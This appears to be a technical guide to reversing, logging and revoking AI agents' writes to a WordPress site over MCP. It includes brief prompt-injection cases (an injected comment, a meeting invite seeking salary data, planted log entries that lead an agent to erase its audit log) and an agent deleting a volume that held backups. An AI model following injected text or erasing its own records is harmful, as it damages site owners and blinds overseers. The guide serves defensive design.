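Reversing a missed error can take one click or be impossible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, whoever undoes the change already has the right to write the old state back, and nobody outside has seen the changed version or acted on it. On a public website, someone often sees or acts on the change within minutes, so the consequences may remain even after the data is restored.

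The main recovery methods differ in what they restore and in whether the agent can destroy them. The times are rough estimates for a small site.

| Way back | What it restores | How fast | Who can use it | Can the agent destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nothing; the public page never changed | At once | Anyone who can edit the draft | Yes, by publishing the draft |
| Revision | Title, text and excerpt of one post | Seconds | Anyone who can edit the post | Yes, if it can delete the post for good |
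| Trash | A whole deleted item | Seconds, until the trash empties | Anyone with rights over the item | Yes, if it can bypass or empty the trash |
| Snapshot before a write | Whatever the server saved | Seconds to minutes | Whoever the server allows | Only if it can reach the snapshots |
| Staging copy | Nothing; the live site never changed | At once | Owner or developer | Only if its credential also works on the live site |
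| Full backup | Everything, as it stood at backup time | Minutes to hours | Administrator or host | Only if it can reach the backup storage |
| Compensating action | Something close to the old state | Seconds to days | Anyone who may make the second change | It can reverse the second change |

### What a revision leaves out

WordPress saves revisions of a post as people edit it, and an editor can restore an older one from the dashboard. By default, a revision contains only the title, main text and excerpt. Developers can add some fields, but WordPress' *_wp_post_revision_fields* rules out others, including the post's address, status, date and author. WP Kama's *_wp_post_revision_fields()* shows the same defaults in the code of version 7.0. WP Kama's *Post Revisions (changes)* adds that a save creates a revision only if a field stored in revisions has changed, so if an agent changes only a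 post's address, the history doesn't show it. PublishPress' *What Post Details Are Stored in WordPress Revisions?* notes that revisions also leave out tags and categories.

Image descriptions are harder to restore. WordPress stores them as metadata, which are extra fields attached to an item. WordPress' *Framework for storing revisions of Post Meta in 6.4* (2023) describes how developers can turn on revision history for a metadata field. This history is off by default and works only for content types that support revisions. At launch, WordPress used it only for footnotes. Uploaded images don't normally support revisions, so when the agent overwrites a description, the old text is lost.

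This affects 100 of the example site's 120 weekly writes. Each one that replaces an older description strictly counts as a permanent write until the MCP server starts saving the old text. Saving it takes little storage. At 250 characters each, a year's 5,200 old descriptions come to 1.3 million characters, about the length of a long novel.

An agent can also destroy revisions. Permanently deleting a post deletes its revisions too, and WordPress's web API lets an account that can delete a post remove single revisions. Some sites keep only a fixed number of revisions per post, so an agent stuck in a loop could save until the last good version is dropped. An agent with the custom drafting role described earlier can't delete posts, so it could destroy revisions only through repeated saves.

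### Trash and the ways around it

On WordPress.com, posts, pages, comments and media that an agent deletes stay in the trash for 30 days, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). Categories and tags have no trash, so deleting them is permanent. WordPress VIP also lists the deletion of menus and menu items as permanent. Its MCP tools can't permanently delete posts or comments, and trying to delete a post that is already in the trash returns an error.

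Another server for the same site may make deletions harder to undo. Sim, a platform for building agents, offers a tool that deletes WordPress.com posts and accepts an optional `force` argument, which bypasses the trash. An editor can get a post back only if the agent deletes it without `force`. A safer deletion tool would leave that argument out.

Someone also has to notice that a trashed post is missing within the 30 days. If the agent moves an old post that few people read to the trash, the site may permanently delete it before anyone notices.

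### Snapshots, staging copies and backups

A snapshot taken just before a write can cover what revisions and trash leave out. *Axtolab AI Connector*, a WordPress plug-in, takes snapshots before and after every write by an agent and lets a person revert any of those writes from an admin page. This description comes from the developer and is not backed by test results.

The server should confirm that the snapshot exists before it allows the write. Waghmare and Sufi built this rule into their system, which withheld the edit every time they made the snapshot unavailable. The agent also must not have access to the snapshots, or a mistake could destroy both the page and its old version.

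If the agent works on a staging copy of the site, the owner can discard bad work. When the work is good, replacing the live database with the copy erases any changes made to the live site in the meantime. If the agent spent two days reorganising tags, for example, two days of readers' comments and editors' corrections would be lost. Transferring only the tags avoids this loss.

Restoring a full backup has the same drawback. Suppose the host backs up the example site at 02:00 and the agent damages some pages at 15:00. Restoring the whole backup would repair the pages but erase 13 hours of everyone else's work. It is usually better to restore the backup to a separate site and copy the undamaged versions of those pages from there. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS's backups were not, because Railway kept them in the volume that the agent deleted.

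### Restoring a tag on 40 posts

Suppose the agent deletes tag 17, "events", which is on 40 of the 400 published posts. WordPress's `wp_delete_term()` function first runs any code that a developer has attached to the `pre_delete_term` hook. It then unlinks the tag from the posts, deletes the tag's metadata and deletes the tag itself. Finally, it passes a copy of the tag and the list of posts to any code attached to the `delete_term` hook.

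A new tag called "events" would be empty and have a new ID number, and the posts' revisions don't include tags. Without a list of the posts that had the old tag, an editor would have to check all 400 posts, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. A backup or a search engine's old copy of the tag's page might contain the list.

To make the deletion reversible, the site must save the tag's name, its web address, its description, any metadata and the numbers of the 40 posts. A category would also need its place in the hierarchy. In the code below, `save_undo_record` stands for a function that the site's developer writes:

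```php
add_action( 'pre_delete_term', function ( $term_id, $taxonomy ) {
    $saved = save_undo_record( array(
        'term'  => get_term( $term_id, $taxonomy ),
        'meta'  => get_term_meta( $term_id ),
        'posts' => get_objects_in_term( $term_id, $taxonomy ),
    ) );
    if ( ! $saved ) {
        throw new RuntimeException( 'No undo record, so no deletion.' );
    }
}, 10, 2 );
```

If saving fails, the error stops the deletion before WordPress has changed anything. The second hook would be easier to use because it supplies the list of posts, but it runs after the metadata is gone, and it doesn't run at all if the deletion stops partway through.

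To restore the tag, the site replays the record:

```php
$tag = term_exists( $record['term']->slug, 'post_tag' );
if ( ! $tag ) {
    $tag = wp_insert_term( $record['term']->name, 'post_tag', array(
        'slug'        => $record['term']->slug,
        'description' => $record['term']->description,
    ) );
    // Add the saved metadata here.
}
foreach ( $record['posts'] as $post_id ) {
    if ( get_post( $post_id ) ) {
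        wp_add_object_terms( $post_id, (int) $tag['term_id'], 'post_tag' );
    }
}
```

Suppose an editor notices the loss two days later. By then, a colleague has created a new "events" tag and added it to 2 of the old posts and 1 new one, and someone has permanently deleted another of the 40. The replay finds the new tag and uses it. It skips the deleted post, leaves the 2 tagged posts as they are, and adds the tag to the remaining 37. The tag is now on 39 old posts and 1 new one. The total is 40 again even though one of the original posts is gone, so comparing totals would be a poor check.

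The replay adds one tag to each post and leaves its other tags alone. Restoring each post's full list of tags from a saved copy would erase any tags that people had added since the copy was made. The new tag has a different number, so a menu that refers to tag 17 by number will still need updating.

### When a batch stops halfway

When WordPress deletes a tag, it removes the tag from each post separately. The WordPress bug report *Optimize wp_delete_term() for large object counts without a default term* says that this can take significant time when a tag has many posts. If a tag is on 40 posts and the request times out after 25, the tag remains on the other 15. The agent will probably try again, and the second attempt saves a second record that lists only those 15 posts. The site has to keep the first record as well, or it can restore only 15 of the 40 links.

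A similar problem can occur with image descriptions. Suppose an agent is writing 100 of them and the connection drops during the 61st, so the agent can't tell whether the server saved it. Sending it again doesn't harm the description, but if the first call succeeded, the server may take a new snapshot that records the agent's text as the original. The server should recognise the repeated call and keep the earlier snapshot.

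After such a failure, someone has to decide whether to finish the batch or reverse the changes that went through. Here the agent should finish, because sixty good descriptions are better than none. If it had been changing a company's name across the site, reversing the changes would make more sense, because a mix of old and new names might look worse than either name alone. Both choices require knowing whether each item succeeded or failed, which one of WordPress VIP's bulk tools reports when it marks form responses as spam. The reversal may also fail partway, so each of its steps must be safe to repeat.

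### Edits that people made afterwards

Restoring the revision from before an agent's edit also removes whatever people have added since, such as a colleague's holiday notice on the contact page. The page's history in WordPress still includes the version with the notice, but someone has to realise that the notice is missing.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a later edit by someone else:

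| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put the old file back | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file for a person |

A three-way merge compares the text before the agent's edit, the text after it and the current text. Each method behaved the same way on all four test files, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so this is closer to one test than four. No test involved two people saving at the same moment. Still, the result is what one would expect from how the methods work.

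The same study shows why matching the original state is a bad test of an undo. The researchers had an agent's tool create a database table, added a row as a later user might, and then undid the creation by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the new row.

### What nobody can recall

Withdrawing a post two minutes after the agent publishes it doesn't reach everything that left the site in those two minutes:

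- E-mails to subscribers are in their inboxes. The editors can send a correction, which some people will read.
- Feed readers may keep the copy they fetched.
- Search engines and web archives may have stored the page. The owner can ask for its removal, and has to wait.
- Webhooks, automatic messages that tell other systems about a new post, may have triggered a social media post or an advertising campaign. Each of those systems needs its own correction.
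- Text from an embargoed draft stays known to whoever read it. An apology to the source is about all that remains.

An ordinary correction can also come too late. An editor can remove the stranger's phone number from the contact page in seconds, but that does not undo the calls readers have already made to it.

A site could prevent some of these effects by waiting 15 minutes after publication before sending e-mails and webhooks, so that an editor who noticed the mistake in time could cancel them. This would also delay notifications about breaking news, and feeds and search engines might still copy the page immediately.

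### GoEX and the first designs for undo

Before MCP existed, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to judge the action in advance. They proposed letting the agent act first if the user could undo the action or knew how much damage it could do. The second condition, which they called damage confinement, was for actions that could not be undone, such as sending an e-mail. GoEX confined damage by providing credentials only for services whose names appeared in the user's request.

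GoEX offered two ways to undo database changes. In the first, a language model wrote a reverse command for each action, and the system tested both commands on a small artificial copy of the database. This let other people keep working, but it depended on the model's reverse command being right. In the second, the database held the change open until the user confirmed it or rolled it back. This guaranteed that the change could be undone, but it slowed the database down.

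In the tag example, a model might well suggest "create the tag" as the reverse of "delete the tag". That command would pass on a test copy without any tagged posts, but on the live site it would not restore the tag's 40 links to posts. For web services, GoEX recorded whether each reverse command had worked, so that the model could be wrong "at most once", but a single error would be enough to lose those links. Patil and colleagues described a design and a working program but reported no measurements of how often its undo succeeded.

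A later paper, *Revisable by Design* (2026), sorts actions into four kinds before they run: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a second action can compensate for at a cost, and those with no remedy. It argues that once an action has run, better tools can lower the cost of compensating for it, but a better model or prompt can't. The undo record for tags is an improvement to the tools, since it gives a deletion a nearly exact inverse.

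*POLAR* (2026) searches for a reverse action before each call and scores what it finds. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, a compensating action loses weight in proportion to what it fails to restore, and an effect outside the system scores zero. By that measure, publishing a post that goes out to subscribers scores zero, even though an editor can withdraw the post.

### The irreversibility budget

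*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a single loss budget shared by all of an organisation's agents, meant to catch losses that build up over many permitted actions. Before each action, software outside the model estimates the loss that would remain after every available remedy. If adding that loss to the running total would exceed the budget, the software refuses the action or passes it to a person.

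The test simulated 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. A price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. With only the limit on each order and a cap on each agent's rate of ordering, the agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. The budget kept every run within the tolerance when its charges were correct. But it refused most of the orders in the rush, and later orders had to wait for it to refill.

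The protection depends on correct charges. When the software charged half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. That figure was 59% when the price alert also made orders harder to cancel, which reduced the share of their value that agents recovered from three quarters to one quarter. The account showed no sign of trouble in these runs. A circuit breaker that stopped the agents once losses reached the limit did worse than a budget with correct charges, because the last purchases had already gone through.

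A small website has little need for a shared budget. In the simulation, ten agents stayed within the limit without one, and the example site has at most three agents, with weekly caps on each tool. It would also be hard to measure all damage in one unit. The owner could count a tag deletion as 200 minutes of repair work without an undo record and 1 minute with one, but minutes can't measure the harm from a broken embargo. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow separate accounts for losses that can't be converted into one another, though the simulation tested only money. A website could still use the idea of counting the damage that would remain after an undo, since a plain cap counts only calls.

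### Letting reversible actions run

John Turner, founder of the WordPress MCP server WPVibe, described a simple rule to Search Engine Journal: "if something can be undone, we let the AI just do it". WPVibe asks for approval before permanent actions, such as deleting a user, and lets ordinary edits through because WordPress keeps a revision. The rule is attractive because it saves people's attention for the actions they can't repair. What it does in practice depends on the meaning of "undone". On the example site, if every new image description replaces an older one, the possible readings give very different results:

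| An action counts as reversible if | Weekly writes that run | Weekly writes that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WordPress can put the data back | 19 | 101 |
| The site can put the data back, using its own snapshots | 120 | 0 |
| Nobody outside could have seen the change | 12 | 108 |

The first reading delays the image descriptions but allows the 2 publications, which can do far more harm. The second allows everything, including the stranger's phone number. The third is safe but requires approval for every change the public can see.

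Waghmare and Sufi's evidence also suggests that a strict version of the rule saves few prompts. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the approval prompts that different rules would have triggered. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their reversibility rule would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a rule that required approval before every write. The reversibility rule caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to one, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but the whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. A third rule, which required approval only for severe actions, would have triggered 1,087 prompts and caught 9 of the 29.

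Deciding which actions are reversible is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones, and most of the others were stricter. Since someone who helped create the scheme disagreed with about half the ratings he reviewed, a site's owner shouldn't rely on a label without testing the undo.

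The rule works better with a second test of how much harm a change could do before someone reverses it. The example site's image descriptions pass both tests once the server saves the old text. The 5 edits to published pages can be reversed but fail the second test, because a reader may act on a wrong phone number or closing time before an editor sees it. The 2 publications can fail both. With a working undo record, the tag deletion could run without a prompt, but that would save only 20 seconds a week. The editors may as well keep the prompt, at least until they have deleted and restored a tag on a staging copy and confirmed that all its links came back.

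## Recording who changed what

After the editors remove a wrong phone number from the contact page, they still need to find out how it got there. They need to know whose agent made the change, which application it ran in and what task it was working on. They also need to know which permission allowed the call, what the call contained, who approved it and what the result was. Without these details, they can't tell a stranger's injected comment from a colleague's typing error, or decide which other pages to check.

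An audit log is a record of actions that an organisation keeps so it can investigate who changed what. The MCP server is a good place to write it, because the server receives every MCP call to the website, along with the call's token and arguments.

### One entry for a live edit

Suppose the agent changes the closing time on the contact page after an editor has approved the edit. The example site's server could write this entry, in an invented format:

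```json
{
  "entry": 20418,
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:05:12Z",
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "person": "editor-2",
  "agent": "site-assistant",
  "client": { "id": "chat.example", "name": "Example Chat", "version": "4.2" },
  "task": { "id": "task-731", "request": "Correct the opening hours on the contact page" },
  "permission": {
    "scope": "posts:write",
    "account": "site-agent",
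    "role": "Editor",
    "policy_version": 14,
    "rule": "task-731/update_page"
  },
  "call": {
    "tool": "update_page",
    "tool_version": 3,
    "page_id": 12,
    "base_revision": 88,
    "before": "Open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00",
    "after": "Open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 18:00"
  },
  "read_before": [ "page 12, revision 88", "comments 5101 to 5114" ],
  "approval": { "by": "editor-2", "time": "2026-10-05T10:05:09Z", "method": "approval page" },
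  "result": { "status": "saved", "revision": 89 },
  "previous_digest": "..."
}
```

| Field | What it shows | Where the server gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `entry`, `time` | The order of events | Its own counter and clock |
| `trace_id` | Which records elsewhere belong to the same work | The client's request |
| `person` | Whose authority the agent used | The verified token |
| `agent`, `client` | Which agent acted, and through which application | The client's registration and its own description of itself |
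| `task` | What the editor asked for | The host, if it passes this on |
| `permission` | Why the call was allowed at that moment | The token, the content system and the policy |
| `call` | The tool, the page and the exact change | The arguments and the stored page |
| `read_before` | What the agent had read from this server | The server's earlier entries |
| `approval` | Who agreed to the change, when and how | The approval page |
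| `result` | Whether the change took effect | The content system's reply |
| `previous_digest` | Whether someone has altered earlier entries | A calculation on the entry before |

The server can't check the editor's request, because it arrives through the host. It can't rely on the client's name either. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should identify themselves on each request, but any program can send any name. A registered identifier is somewhat better evidence, but according to the protocol's guidance, a program on the user's own computer can pose as a legitimate client by presenting that client's identifier and collecting the login code at a local address.

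The server should write one log entry before it saves a page and another afterwards. If the connection drops in between, the first entry still shows which page someone should check.

### What the page's history leaves out

WordPress's revisions cover only 17 of the example site's 120 weekly writes: the 12 draft edits and the 5 edits to published pages.

Even for those 17 writes, the history names only an account. If the agent uses an editor's account, its edit appears as the editor's own. If the agent has its own account, the history shows that the agent made the edit but not which of the three editors asked for it.

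The log therefore needs two names: the agent that acted and the person it acted for. OAuth has a standard for exchanging tokens that can express both. The relevant part of such a token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "editor-2",
  "act": { "sub": "site-assistant" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and the `act` field identifies the actor using the token. If the agent hands the image descriptions to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's token can list both agents, one nested inside the other.

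Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have a valid credential but nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without a credential because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They caution that surveys from vendors and associations may reflect commercial interests, so the figure is only a rough indication.

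The review rates an MCP server with OAuth as only partly meeting its attribution requirement, because the token doesn't identify the human sponsor. That seems too strict for the example site, where the server can take the user's identity from the verified token, as it does in the two-step write. But the token identifies the person who consented to the connection, perhaps weeks ago, so it can't show whether a colleague typed today's request into that person's open chat window.

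Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, does better in the review because Amazon verifies the identity of the role behind every call and manages the audit log. However, the human sponsor is missing from that log too.

### Joining the records of three systems

The host has the conversation, the MCP server has the log entry, and WordPress has revision 89. These records can be linked if each system stores the same correlation number, which identifies one piece of work.

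The July revision of MCP settled the names of the fields for this. Developers had already been sending such numbers, but Model Context Protocol notes that differing names would break the links between logs. For the contact page, the client would add this to its call:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The long second part identifies the whole trace and stays the same from system to system. The server stores it as `trace_id`. The third part changes with each step because it identifies only that step. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how a trace can start in the host, pass through the client and the MCP server to whatever the server calls, and appear as one tree in a monitoring tool.

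WordPress revisions have no field for this number, but the log entry contains the revision's number. An editor who finds a mistake in revision 89 can therefore look up entry 20418, then use its trace number to find the conversation in the host's records. Without these links, the editor would have to match the records by time, which is unreliable if the clocks differ or if several agents were busy in the same minute.

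These trace fields are a convention, so some clients may not send them. If a client doesn't, the server should create its own number and return it with the result. The server shouldn't use the number to track what a session has read, because the client chooses it. MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level, and a client that started a new trace for each call could escape the rule against live writes after reading an embargoed draft. It would be safer to link that rule to the person and client in the verified token.

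Neither ordinary tracing nor MCP's Logging feature is a substitute for an audit log. Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of traces. The Logging feature sends messages from the server to the client, and the July revision deprecated it in favour of OpenTelemetry (an open standard for monitoring data) and, for local servers, standard error output.

Surapani and colleagues find that existing methods can support good audit records within one organisation, but that nothing reliably joins records across several. Even the example site could have this problem if an AI company runs the chat application and a hosting company runs WordPress. All the records must also last until someone needs them. Copying the editor's request into the site's own log preserves it if the chat application deletes the conversation first.

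### Refused calls, new scopes and changed rules

A log that records only successful edits can miss an attack. Suppose the policy blocks a correction that includes the stranger's phone number, and the agent tries again with only the new hours. The successful edit looks ordinary, and only the blocked call shows that one of the 14 comments may contain an injected instruction.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The enforcement point refuses both the salary lookup and the e-mail, and records the rule that applied, the result and the untrusted sources that influenced the call. The user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the agent's permission. Because the user sees the reason for the refusal, they can make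 a more informed choice than if they were only asked "Allow this action?".

Each time a token's scope increases, the log entry should include the scopes requested, which of them were granted and a correlation ID. On the example site, five such entries in the first week would show how a read-only token gained `tags:delete`.

The log should record changes to the rules as well as changes to the site. If the owner raises the weekly cap on image descriptions from 150 to 300 after a redesign, the log should show who raised it and for how long. Otherwise, someone who later finds 280 changes in one week could think the cap had failed. The `policy_version` field lets an investigator judge an old call by the rules in force at the time. The `tool_version` field records which version of a tool ran, because a developer may change what `update_page` does without changing its name.

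### Why the agent's explanation isn't evidence of cause

An agent's explanation of a bad edit is new text, not a record of what produced the earlier call, though many people would ask for an explanation first, as PocketOS's founder did. The wording of the question can also shape the answer, so if the editor asks, "Did a comment tell you to do this?", the model may say yes only because the question suggested it.

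An explanation the agent gives before the edit has a similar weakness, because text that can influence the edit can also influence the explanation. A tool could require a `reason` argument, and the log could store it as a record of what the agent told the editor. Signatures don't remove this weakness. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can prove that the holder of a key authorised something, but not that a person intended the particular effect, because a model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the request and the call.

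The editors can use the `read_before` field to see what the agent read before the edit. If the wrong phone number also appears in comment 5109, and the agent read that comment two minutes before the edit, injection is a likely explanation, but the editors should still check whether someone typed the number into the chat. The field covers only this server, so an e-mail that the agent read through another server would appear only in the host's records.

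For stronger evidence, a developer could repeat the task many times on a staging copy, with and without the comment, keeping the model and the rest of the conversation the same. If the wrong number appears only when the comment is present, the comment probably caused the edit. The log should keep a copy of the comment's text for this test, in case a moderator deletes the original.

### What existing logs record

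Webhosting.today reports that WordPress.com records agents' changes in its Activity Log "with full attribution". The log is a feature of Jetpack, a plug-in from the company behind WordPress.com, and Jetpack's *Activity* announced it for both Jetpack and WordPress.com sites. According to Jetpack's documentation, an entry records the activity, its time, and the user's name, e-mail address, role and account numbers. Some entries also include an IP address and a user agent, which is text a program sends to identify itself. The documentation lists no field for the AI agent, the task or the approval, so "full attribution" probably means attribution to an account.

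Jetpack has a separate log for AI agents, which according to Jetpack shows MCP tool executions, "including what action was performed and when". *MCP Logs*, a third-party WordPress plug-in, records much more:

| Detail | Activity Log | Jetpack's agent log | MCP Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Client | Sometimes, through the user agent | Not mentioned | Only what the request happens to include |
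| Task | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A session number, but no task |
| Arguments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, up to 64 KB per request |
| Result | The completed activity | The action | The response, and success or failure |
| Approval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only if the request contains it |

The Activity Log is also hard to use for an investigation. Only Administrators can open it, and nobody can export it. The free Jetpack plan shows the latest 20 events. If every write by the example site's agent counted as an event, 20 events would cover little more than a day. More expensive plans show 30 days or a year, though only 1,000 events at a time. Jetpack's list of recorded activities includes posts, comments, plug-ins and settings but not image descriptions or tags. The owner should test whether the log records changes to those two.

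As of version 1.1.0, MCP Logs recognises MCP traffic by the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which the July revision of MCP removed. The plug-in lets requests without the header pass through "silently", so it could miss every edit by an up-to-date client while the owner believes the log is complete.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete its own records can destroy the evidence of a mistake, or of an attack that made it misbehave. An early version of the MCP Logs plug-in gave agents tools to read and erase the log. Someone could plant instructions in a log entry, and an Administrator's agent that read the entry might follow them and erase the whole log. The attacker didn't need an account, because the plug-in recorded requests before checking permissions.

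Version 1.1.0 fixed both flaws, and agents no longer get the deletion tools by default. But the log is still in the site's own database, where any program or agent with an Administrator's Application Password can delete it through WordPress's web API.

It is safer to send each entry to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or remove old ones. The storage should be outside the website, and neither the agent nor the editors' computers should hold a credential that can delete from it. Wordfence, a security plug-in for WordPress, offers a partial version of this. According to Wordfence, some of its modes send events to a log on its own central service. The "All Events" mode includes edits to posts and records who made each change, but not the content.

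Each entry's `previous_digest` field contains a digest of the entry before it, which makes tampering easier to detect. For example, changing entry 20,000 would break the link to entry 20,001. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later digest or remove the newest entries. The server can guard against this by sending the latest digest to a separate system each day. The chain can't reveal a call that never reached the log, such as one that went directly to WordPress's web API.

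The server also needs a rule for when the log is unavailable. If the server refuses live writes until the log returns, the record stays complete, but a logging fault stops all the agent's public edits. A small site can probably accept that, because its editors can still work in the dashboard.

The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a 2026 concept paper. According to Surapani and colleagues, the centre identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. It also said that organisations' existing audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate work to one another. The paper isn't a finished standard that a site's owner could follow.

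### Private data and volume

A complete log can duplicate the data the site wants to protect. If each `save_draft` entry contains the full text, anyone who can open the log can read embargoed drafts. For drafts, the log can store the revision number and a digest of the text, since WordPress already has the text. A digest gives little protection to a short value such as a phone number, because someone can calculate the digest of every possible number and look for a match.

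Credentials should never reach the log. MCP Logs once stored some of them in plain text because its list of headers to remove used hyphens, which WordPress changes to underscores, so three entries never matched. A developer can test for this by sending a request with a fake token and searching the log for it.

Comments may contain names, e-mail addresses and other personal data. European data protection law limits how much of this an organisation may keep, but Surapani and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much an agent's audit trail needs. The example site could reasonably keep the text of comments for 30 days and the other fields for a year. An outside service may keep data longer than its users expect. Jetpack, for example, moves old activity data out of the site's log and into long-term storage, where it stays indefinitely.

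The log's volume is manageable for a small site. If the agent makes ten reads for every write, it makes about 69,000 calls a year, which take up less than 140 MB at 2 KB an entry. Storing the full request and response, at MCP Logs' limit of 64 KB each, could take almost 9 GB, which is a lot to add to the database of a site with 400 posts.

Nobody will read 69,000 entries, so the server should alert the editors to the few that may need attention, such as refused live writes, new scopes and policy changes. The rest can stay in storage until someone finds a mistake on a page.

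## Ending an agent's access

Once the editors have used the log to find which agent put the wrong phone number on the contact page, they will probably want to end its access. Clicking "Disconnect" in the chat application may not be enough, because the agent's current token could stay valid for another hour, and a password in a configuration file could stay valid for years.

### Four ways access can end

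An agent's access can end because its task is finished, a time limit runs out, the agent gives up a permission, or a person revokes it.

It would be natural to end an agent's access when its task ends, but MCP has no signal for that. The user asks for the opening hours to be corrected in a chat, and neither the website nor the authorization server can detect when the agent has finished. The token therefore stays valid after the last edit.

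A lease is a permission that expires automatically after a set time. An access token with an expiry time is a simple lease, and the Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens without specifying how long they should last. But a client may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user, so the agent's access can outlast any single access token. Tabata considers refresh tokens important for agents that keep working long after the user's first interaction.

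A client can also give up a token early. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a client can send to tell the authorization server it no longer needs a token, for example because the user has uninstalled the application. MCP doesn't build on this standard, so it doesn't require clients to send the request. The request also cancels the whole token, so it is a clumsy way to drop only `tags:delete`, and MCP has no procedure for giving up a single scope.

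Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Extensions* lists two official extensions. It describes both as ways to obtain or control access and doesn't mention returning a scope. One is for background programs that log in without a user. These programs have no user consent to withdraw, so someone has to disable the program's own credential to end its access.

The other extension lets an organisation manage access through its identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that central revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". The identity provider can immediately stop approving new tokens, but the description doesn't cover access tokens that clients already hold. IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), the draft standard behind the extension, gives examples in which the identity provider's signed statement lasts 5 minutes and the resulting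 access token lasts 24 hours. If a site copied these sample values, a departed freelancer's agent could still edit drafts the next morning.

### Revoking access in order

When an agent is damaging the site, the editors should start with whatever stops the next write fastest:

1. Disable the tool. If the MCP server refuses every call to `update_page`, it doesn't matter which token the agent has.
2. Revoke the refresh token, so that the client can't renew its access.
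3. Invalidate the current access token, or wait for it to expire if the server can't do that.
4. Disable the account that the agent uses in the content system. This also catches credentials for that account that nobody remembered.
5. Stop scheduled jobs, which can change the site without any further call.

Editors should first cancel any job due within minutes. WordPress will publish a post the agent scheduled for 14:05 even if the agent lost its token at 14:00. Editors should also cancel any edit that someone has approved but the server hasn't yet saved.

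For the first step, WordPress VIP's *Activate and configure Secure MCP* describes how to pause all agent access without losing each application's settings. WordPress VIP applies a combined change to its MCP toolsets as one transaction and restores the previous configuration if any part fails. This prevents a partly applied change, but a failed attempt to switch off access could leave it all on, so the administrator should check the result with a test call.

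The second step is usually a button, but behind it the client or the authorization server does the equivalent of this:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.site.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=...&token_type_hint=refresh_token&client_id=...
```

A 200 status in reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the server revoked a working token. Under the token revocation standard, the server also sends 200 if the token was already invalid. AuthHero, an authorization server, replies with 200 to a request to revoke an access token but doesn't look the token up, so the token keeps working until it expires. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

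A good revocation screen helps people decide which applications to disconnect. Kolleno's *Manage and Disconnect MCP Apps* describes a screen that shows when the user granted each application access, when the application last used it, when it expires and which companies' data it covers. A disconnected client has to ask for authorization again. A colleague who recognizes the consent page may simply approve the request, so editors should tell one another why they disconnected the agent.

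The fourth step is much easier if the agent has its own account, because disabling a borrowed account also locks out its owner. In WordPress, removing the account's role is safer than deleting the account, since deletion also requires deciding what to do with everything the account wrote. The Agent Abilities for MCP plug-in rechecks the user's capabilities before every call, so removing a role takes effect at the next call. This step also covers the MCP server's separate credential for the content system, because revoking the client's tokens may not invalidate it.

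### The hour after consent ends

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs for access tokens. A self-contained token includes everything the MCP server needs to validate it, such as its scopes and expiry time, so the server can accept it without contacting another system. The other design is a string that refers to a record at the authorization server, and the MCP server looks up that record on every call.

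Suppose the client renews its token at 14:00 and receives one that is valid for 60 minutes. Seconds later, an editor withdraws consent:

| Time | Event | Server that only reads the token | Server that looks up the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The editor withdraws consent | Receives no notice | Will find the grant cancelled |
| 14:01 | The agent edits page 12 | Saves the edit | Refuses with status 401 |
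| 14:59 | The agent edits page 30 | Saves the edit | Refuses with status 401 |
| 15:00 | The token expires, and the client tries to renew it | Refuses further calls; the renewal fails | Has refused since 14:01 |

The self-contained token is still genuine and unexpired at 14:59, so a server that only reads the token will accept the call. In an hour, an agent with no cap on edits could edit every published post several times.

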